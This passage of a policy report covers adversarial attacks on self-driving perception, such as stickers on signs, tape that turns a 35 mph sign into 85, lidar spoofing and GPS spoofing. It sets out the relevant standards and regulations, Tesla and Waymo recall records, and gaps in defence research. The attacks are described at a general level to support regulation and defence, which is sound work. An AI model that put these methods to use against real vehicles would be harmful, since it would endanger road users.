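Whether ISO 21448 applies depends on intent. The standard covers a sticker that advertises a concert but not an identical one designed to fool the car, even though the network responds to the same pixels in both cases. A manufacturer with separate safety and security teams therefore has to make sure that one of them takes responsibility for the sticker.

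Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is. One example scale in the standard adds points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If an expert (6 points) can design the sticker within a month (4) using public knowledge and ordinary equipment (0), the total is 10, and the feasibility is high. If the expert also needs confidential details of the network (7), the total is 17, or medium. If the work then also takes up to six months (17 instead of 4), the total is 30, or very low.

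The rating therefore depends on whether stickers designed for public models also work on the car, which engineers can find out only by testing. It can also change suddenly, because once somebody publishes a working pattern, a layman can print it in an afternoon and the score falls to zero.

### What UN Regulation 155 requires

Unlike voluntary standards, Regulation 155 is mandatory for carmakers selling new cars in the EU. The consolidated text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), defines cybersecurity as protection against "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". This definition may not cover an adversarial sticker on a road sign, because the sticker touches no component of the car.

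An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. They include false satellite-navigation messages, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which the annex gives the example of a magnet disturbing a gearbox sensor. Lidar spoofing fits this list fairly well. Altered road signs are not on it, but manufacturers must also assess "any other relevant risk". Researchers have published sign attacks since 2017, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about them.

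If the manufacturer identifies the sticker as a risk, it must implement a proportionate countermeasure and test it before approval. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is incomplete or the testing insufficient. After the sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks, report at least once a year, and get a new certificate for its management system every three years.

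The annex's countermeasures suit hacking better than deception. To counter false satellite messages, the vehicle must verify that the messages are authentic. This works for radio messages that carry a digital signature, but not for a stop sign, which has none. To counter falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed, the annex suggests comparing data from different sources. Sensor cross-checks use the same principle. The annex gives no figure for how often any measure must succeed.

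A new supplement may clarify what UN Regulation 155 covers. The responsible UN working party approved it in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, including those that may hand control back to a driver. *UN Regulation 185* falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted for the global regulation.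 Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country may turn into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) officially notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. At least 13 of the 62 members would have to object by the end of January 2027 to block it.

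Under both sets of rules, the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, plan safe fallbacks, and monitor their vehicles after sale. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". Authorities review the safety case and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

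Comparing a car with a careful human driver could help a regulator who wants to account for attacks. Such a driver still recognises a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives past the sign performs worse. The comparison is less useful for lidar attacks, because a human driver has no lidar to deceive. The regulator would then have to ask whether a human would have seen the pedestrian that the attacker hid from the car.

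Cybersecurity is part of the requirements, but the details are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on which incidents manufacturers should report. The proposal would replace "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" (an ECU is one of the car's computers) with any identified cybersecurity threat to an ECU. An adversarial sticker does not compromise the ECU, so the original wording would probably miss it. The new wording might include it, if a false input counts as a threat to the computer that receives it.

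The working party has also begun a second phase. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to determine why such a system acted as it did. The United Kingdom suggested possible rules for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive, as happened in San Francisco during the 2025 power cut. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

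### National rules

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules, set by the European Commission. The rules require vehicles to meet performance requirements and pass tests, and they require documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks over its whole lifetime.

The United States does not require government approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which mostly concern physical equipment. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can exempt unconventional vehicles from the existing standards, and AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026) records such an exemption for the robotaxi company Zoox. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting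 comments until 31 July 2027. The 15 proposed chapters include ones on safety cases and remote assistance, but none is specifically about cybersecurity.

NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity advice is more explicit than the binding UN text. It advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs, blinded cameras, lidar spoofing and inputs that trigger false detections in machine learning. American manufacturers have therefore been officially warned about the sticker attack on road signs, but no federal rule specifically requires them to test against it.

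Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard similar to that in the UN rules. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government announced plans to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

China is preparing a mandatory standard based on the global regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard will set more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that by June the drafting was finished and the standard was awaiting approval. The standard includes standardised test scenarios,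 so it may rely more on fixed tests than the UN rules do.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The article covers attacks under cybersecurity. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err.

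The EU AI Act sets no minimum levels of accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to state the levels that the provider tested, but the provider has wide discretion over how to measure them. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

These duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I.

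Cars are an exception. AI safety components in cars can count as high-risk under Article 6, but Article 2(2) exempts them from most of the Act, including Article 15, because EU vehicle-approval law is in Section B of Annex I. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so Article 15 can affect a car's pedestrian detector only through those rules. Kshirsagar's statement that the Act classifies autonomous vehicles as high-risk systems subject to mandatory conformity assessment is therefore only partly right.

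A waterworks may have to comply directly and sooner. Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned monitor that tracks pressure to prevent an accident would fall under Article 15 from December 2027. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so a monitor that only detects intruders would not. A monitor used for both purposes would probably fall under Article 15.

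### Aircraft and machines

Civil aviation is also in Section B, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own approach. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them under their supervision. EASA proposes replacing the usual tracing of software to written requirements with "learning assurance", which means controlling and documenting the data, training and verification. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. Even when such guidance is final, manufacturers can show compliance another way.

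In 2019, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE began joint work on a standard for developing and certifying aircraft and air-traffic products that contain machine learning. The standard, called ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), would give manufacturers a recognised process, but following a standard does not count as proof of compliance until an aviation authority accepts that standard.

The EU Machinery Regulation addresses attackers more directly, requiring control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risk, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers need an outside assessment for safety components that learn and change their own behaviour. The regulation applies to factory robots and similar machines, while approved road vehicles and aircraft come under their own laws. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also listed machinery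 in Section A of Annex I, where Article 15 applies directly.

### Should the law set a robustness threshold?

Words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate" let two authorities reach different conclusions about the same car. Under the 1958 agreement, the other countries must accept one authority's approval, so manufacturers have a reason to apply where the tests are easiest. To prevent this, Regulation 155 requires an authority to upload its assessment method and minimum performance levels to a database before it first grants approvals under that method, and other authorities can comment. Thresholds may therefore exist in practice, but the database is closed to the public, so buyers cannot use them to compare cars.

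A legal minimum would be easier to enforce and would discourage manufacturers from testing only against weak attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that standards and regulations give no direct technical assurance of robustness. A company could follow every required process and still sell a car with a detector that is easily fooled.

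Opponents can argue that manufacturers would optimise for the test. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A perception developer could pass without cheating. If the law specified 20 printed patterns, the developer could train the detector on those 20, but a new pattern might still defeat it.

A fixed test could also become obsolete while a car model is still in production. A lidar test based on the best attack of 2020 would inject less than a hundredth of the false points that later equipment can. Choosing a measure is just as difficult, because the sign-hiding attack with the best laboratory results did not work on any of the four commercial cars.

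Some participants in the UN discussions prefer to regulate company processes instead of setting technical requirements. GlobalAutoRegs describes one such proposal, an "AI Management System" that would cover data and model development. Such a rule would go out of date slowly, but it would be open to the objection Tekeste and colleagues raise.

Regulators could also monitor cars in service. A European Commission paper presented in October 2026 tested warning indicators on recordings of American driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These indicators could show that a car often follows too closely, but they would be unreliable under attack if the car calculated them from its own perception, because an attack that makes the vehicle ahead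 seem 20 m farther away would also make the recorded distance look safe.

The objections are strongest against a permanent, published list of attacks. A regulator could instead set a threshold for the whole car, such as a maximum failure rate in staged approaches, and let independent testers design new attacks for each model within a fixed time and budget. Manufacturers could not train on the test, and testers could adopt new methods as researchers publish them. The result would depend on the testers' skill, so a weak laboratory might pass a dangerous car. Regulators could check each laboratory by giving it a vehicle with a known weakness, much as the organisers of the network-verification competition hid counterexamples in their problems. This test would cost more than a fixed one and set only a minimum, so the manufacturer would still need a safety case for attacks that the testers did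 not try.

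## How far are laboratory defences from the perception systems now in use?

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker injured someone by fooling the perception model of a vehicle in ordinary service. Accidental perception failures have killed people, and US regulators have published details of several. A manufacturer deciding what to fix next will therefore usually address accidental failures before laboratory attacks.

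### Attacks and demonstrations

Accounts of attacks on transport often mix crimes with experiments. *Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025) opens with "documented incidents" that include lidar spoofing and falsified camera data. These examples appear to come from research papers, and the survey credits researchers with taking over a car's steering and brakes through its internal network.

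Some experiments have used production cars. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab put three small stickers on a road and made a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The cameras in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85, and the cruise control began to accelerate. Both teams staged their tests. The activists who immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones acted on public streets, but they exploited the cars' fallback behaviour without fooling a perception model.

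The lack of confirmed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because an investigator may not recognise an attack. Someone can remove a sticker before the police arrive, and the car's log may show only a missed detection.

Satellite navigation is the one sensor that people deliberately attack on a large scale. The International Air Transport Association reported that GPS signal losses on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, though some of the rise may reflect the recovery of air traffic after the pandemic. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. The maritime data company Windward counted more than 900 ships a day with disrupted positions in and around the Gulf in June 2025. It also attributed the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia near Jeddah in May 2025 to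 GPS jamming.

Much of this interference comes from armed forces trying to stop drones and missiles, not airliners or cargo ships. Airliners can usually continue because they also have inertial sensors, radio beacons and a crew. But the terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a false warning. Crews that have learned to ignore these warnings are less protected against flying into terrain.

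These attacks deceive a radio receiver, not a neural network, so they provide no evidence about sticker or lidar attacks. They do suggest that attacks become common only when someone has a strong motive and a device that affects everything within many kilometres. A lidar spoofer, by contrast, has to track one car at a time.

### Tesla's camera monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a runtime monitor to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras.

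NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes in reduced visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. The fastest driver in the simulator study of takeovers needed 1.9 seconds, so a warning that late leaves too little time to take over. Tesla's answers to the investigators revealed further crashes, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

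Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began to develop an improved monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a new way of reading the camera sensors had eliminated the problem with glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed the update or which cars had it.

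The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes such an analysis as often the last step before a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency was still gathering evidence in July 2026.

Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor worked. Tesla also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. The same limits would make it hard for Tesla to identify a crash that an attacker caused.

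The crashes show that the monitor failed in the conditions for which Tesla built it. Low sun is common and undisguised. If the monitor misses it, there is little reason to expect the monitor to detect a printed patch designed to look unremarkable.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's robotaxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and no driver supervises them. Waymo describes three recent faults in filings published by the regulator, NHTSA: *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 (2025), 26E026 (2026) and 26E035 (2026). Two more recalls followed in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The table gives the causes as Waymo reported them.

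| Report filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its stop signals were still active | The software concluded that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | The car detected the water but continued | Limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
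| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | The software failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both | Software update, completed on 29 June |
| November 2026 | Not stated | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | "Unusual circumstances" | In development, with US freeway service suspended |
| November 2026 | Not stated | Collided after following a police officer's directions | Something briefly obstructed the officer | Software update, completed on 6 November |

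Of the three faults with detailed reports, only the one in construction zones was a recognition failure. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In the other two faults, the car detected the bus or the water but then made a bad decision, so a hardened detector would not have helped.

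The flooding case also shows that an operator can act quickly without new software. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. It could respond to a newly published attack by keeping its cars off the affected road or out of the conditions in which the attack works. A company that has sold its cars to private owners has less control over where they go.

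It is less certain whether the software remedies worked. In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of the school-bus remedy because most of the recorded violations had occurred after Waymo reported installing it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both can be true if the first fix was incomplete and later ones worked. Also in November, California barred the cars from its freeways over construction-zone incidents, less than five months after the whole fleet had received the remedy for such zones.

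### What crash rates measure

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its recall record. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by two technology publications support the claim that the cars are safer. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians.

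These rates count crashes per mile by outcome. They reflect how the whole vehicle performs, including its fallbacks, and how other drivers react, so they are a good measure of what passengers and pedestrians experience. But they measure perception poorly, because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and happens not to hit them adds nothing to the count.

The school-bus fault, for example, led to no collision that Waymo knows of, so it left the crash rate unchanged. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that one Waymo car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

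The peer-reviewed study also covers only miles driven up to January 2025, before the freeway incidents and before a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. As far as anyone knows, those miles included few attacks or none, so the cars may well crash much less often than human drivers and still be easy to deceive.

### The research in 2022 and since

The best baseline for academic work on attacks is *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, a review that Junjie Shen and colleagues published in 2022 and revised in 2024. It covers 53 papers from 2017 onwards, mostly from leading conferences. Shen and colleagues examine whether each attack or defence would matter to a driving vehicle, and they identify six gaps.

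| Gap | Finding in the review | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the whole system | 74.6% of works tested only a component | More closed-loop and road tests, but few with sensor fusion |
| Defences | 14.3% of works, none aimed at preventing attacks | Many more defences, mostly tested on images |
| Attacks through software or networks | 11.1% of attacks | Surveys still tend to treat them separately from perception |
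| Attacks on prediction and planning | None | Attacks on both |
| Goals other than wrong driving | 3.7% on privacy, none on making a component unavailable | Some tests of delayed sensor data |
| Published code | 7 of 34 papers from security conferences | Some releases, including one announced by Wang and colleagues |

The first gap affects how useful the other results are. Only 7.4% of papers on attacks against camera-based object detection, the most studied subject, tested the effect on the vehicle, whereas every attack paper in drone security research did. Shen and colleagues blame cost and danger, since a suitable car costs around $250,000 and most of the attacks are meant to make it crash. They also cite an estimate that an attack can fool a detector in up to 98% of images and still fail to affect the tracker that uses the detector's output.

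*PASS*, by Hu, Shen and colleagues, describes a simulator used in a hacking competition, where contestants designed a patch for the side of a truck to make a self-driving car crash into it. One patch hid the truck from the detector more than 60% of the time, but the tracker did not lose the truck and the car did not crash. Only a few patches worked for long enough to cause a collision. The paper also counted 23 studies that attacked camera detection, 20 of which had tested only the detection component.

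Later work has done the most to close the gap in research on attacks against prediction and planning. Whole-system testing has also progressed, but unevenly. Work from this period includes the road tests of commercial cars and roadside lidar spoofing, and the closed-loop experiments with OpenPilot. But Khan and colleagues found that few studies test systems that fuse several sensors.

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviewed research up to May 2025 and classified 32 papers on autonomous systems since 2020 as work on defences and 17 as work on attacks. In the earlier review, attacks outnumbered defences by six to one. This difference does not show that the shortage of defences has ended, because the two counts are not comparable. The later one includes papers that only survey or benchmark defences, and it does not require a defence to address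 an attack that is feasible on a vehicle.

Shen and colleagues also recommended certified robustness, which none of the papers they reviewed had applied to driving. Researchers have since certified traffic-sign classifiers against patches, though only with digital images. In 2025 Noruzoliaee and Nazari still listed certified guarantees and standard benchmarks among the field's open problems.

### What a defence costs in ordinary driving

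A manufacturer pays for a defence on every trip but benefits only when somebody attacks. Let q be the share of trips that attackers target, b the share of those trips on which the defence prevents harm, and c the share of ordinary trips on which the defence itself causes equally serious harm. If attacks are rare, the defence reduces total harm only when

q·b > c.

If one trip in a million is attacked and the defence works half the time, c, the rate of harmful errors the defence makes on ordinary trips, must be below one in two million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million ordinary trips without a harmful error by the defence. If one trip in a thousand were attacked, the break-even rate would be one harmful error in 2,000 trips. The decision therefore depends heavily on q, the share of trips attacked, which nobody can measure in advance. A company that has never confirmed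 an attack has little commercial reason to assume that q is high.

Lost accuracy is the most obvious part of c. In the RobustBench comparison, hardened image classifiers lose 8 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. The comparison uses single images, and a tracker that follows objects across frames would recover some of the loss. Even so, few developers would accept such a drop in a pedestrian detector to protect against an attack they have never encountered.

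False alarms are also a problem. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason. These complaints and the crashes in glare and dust illustrate why alarm thresholds are hard to set. If a car treated its camera input as unreliable more readily, it would probably avoid some collisions with objects its cameras miss, but it would also brake unnecessarily more often, with traffic behind it.

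Some defences are also too slow to keep up with a car's sensors. PatchCleanser processed about two images a second on a workstation graphics card, while a car's camera may take 20. Of the defences in Shen and colleagues' review, four added negligible delay and one could not keep up with the camera and lidar. The papers on the rest gave too little information to tell. Only two of the eight defence papers proposed a defence that needed almost no extra computing resources, which matters in a car whose processor is already fully occupied.

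Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defences on speed, ability to cope with new threats, interpretability and efficient use of resources. This improves on papers that report only a success rate. However, a defence could score well on all four and still make a car brake for shadows, so a manufacturer would also want scores for false alarms and for accuracy on ordinary roads.

### Testing a system from the outside

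Academic defences also tend to address attackers that a manufacturer may not consider realistic. Two thirds of the attacks in the 2022 review were white-box, meaning the attacker knew the model's internals, so they do not show what someone without that knowledge could do to a particular car with a printed pattern. The defences, by contrast, were mostly tested against attackers that were too weak, since only three of the eight papers tried any form of adaptive attack, which is designed to get around a specific defence.

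Researchers could settle some of these questions by testing real products, but the products are closed. Wang and colleagues point out that no effective general method exists for reverse-engineering commercial sign recognition. Before their road tests, researchers had tried only two published sign attacks on a commercial system, each on a single car model. Wang and colleagues estimate that their own results apply to at least a third of such systems sold in the United States in 2023, compared with at most 3.8% for the earlier work. The team chose to keep the tested cars anonymous, so owners cannot tell from the paper which one of the models missed stop signs.

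Missing code slows efforts to improve defences. Among papers on sensor attacks from security conferences, only one in 12 had released its attack code, partly because a lidar spoofer is mostly hardware. Shen and colleagues suggest publishing circuit diagrams, parts lists and procedures, and note that one early lidar team did so and others were able to build on its work. They also suggest releasing software models of how an attack changes sensor data, so that teams without a laser can test defences. Such releases could also help attackers, but it is hard to develop a working defence against an attack that nobody else can reproduce.

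### Retesting after every update

A defence that passes its tests can stop working when the software around it changes. Waymo's school-bus fault arose this way, though it did not involve an attack. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, and it had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus.

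Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, found the first known case on 22 September, and started to install a fix on 5 November. The fleet covered roughly 14 million miles in those seven weeks, based on the two million miles a week that NPR attributes to the regulator. NHTSA's file links 12 traffic citations to the fault, or about one for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test drive of 100,000 miles would have had only an 8% chance of producing a citation. The true rate of violations was higher, because the police do not see every one, but random driving would still have been an inefficient way to find the fault.

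Waymo found the fault by monitoring a large fleet, which works for faults that ordinary traffic triggers. If an update had instead weakened the car's resistance to a printed pattern, normal driving would not have revealed it, and someone would have had to repeat the attacks to find it.

Showing a failure rate below 1% requires about 300 successful approaches in a row for one set of attacks in one set of conditions. Testing ten sets of attacks in four kinds of light would take 12,000 approaches, or 1,000 hours at five minutes each. A single test track working 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks, more than twice the 11 weeks between the faulty Waymo release and its replacement.

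Simulation could remove much of this burden. For the attacks they tried, Shen and colleagues found that results in an industry-grade simulator correlated highly with those in the physical world. Recomputing a certificate is also quick by comparison, since MRCert needed only 34 hours for 50,000 images. A manufacturer could rerun simulated attacks and certificates for every release and test only a small sample on the track, provided that it regularly checks that simulated results still match those on the track.

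### What companies may already do

All of this evidence comes from outside the companies, which have good reasons to keep their defences secret. Publishing a defence helps attackers design an adaptive attack, and admitting that a defence is needed could alarm customers. Some companies do take part openly in the research. For example, five of the researchers behind the 2022 review worked at Baidu Security, part of the company that develops the Apollo driving software.

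Ordinary engineering probably blocks some attacks unintentionally. Trackers reject brief errors, and some commercial cars remember a sign once they have detected it. Driverless cars also rely on detailed maps, so a sticker that hides a stop sign from the camera may have no effect if the sign is already on the map. This protection is limited, however. In the Phoenix incidents, the cars drove into closures that the road authority had planned in advance. Maps also give attackers a new target. According to Shen and colleagues, a Waymo car that detects roadworks shares the change with the rest of the fleet in real time, and none of the papers they reviewed had studied attacks on such updates.

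Lopez Pellicer and colleagues call industry practice for detecting attacks on GPS, radar and lidar relatively mature. For lidar, this is hard to reconcile with road tests in which a roadside device hid a pedestrian from two recent models, although those tests did not include any checks a robotaxi company may add to the sensor.

In public statements, companies mostly dispute the importance of particular attacks. Tesla said of the road stickers that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. That is how the system is supposed to work, but it depends on the driver noticing in time, and a robotaxi has no driver. Mobileye, which made the camera that misread the speed-limit sign, said that the tape could also confuse a human reader and that self-driving cars would not rely on cameras alone. McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly,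 so replacing old hardware had stopped at least that attack.

Surveys of practitioners give some idea of the defences companies don't disclose. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations came from many industries and the interviews are more than six years old, so they are weak evidence about today's carmakers. But they do count against assuming that a company has good defences when it says nothing about them.

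The tests on commercial cars leave the same uncertainty, because nobody outside the manufacturers can tell whether the cars that resisted the stickers had a deliberate defence or the stickers did not suit their detectors.
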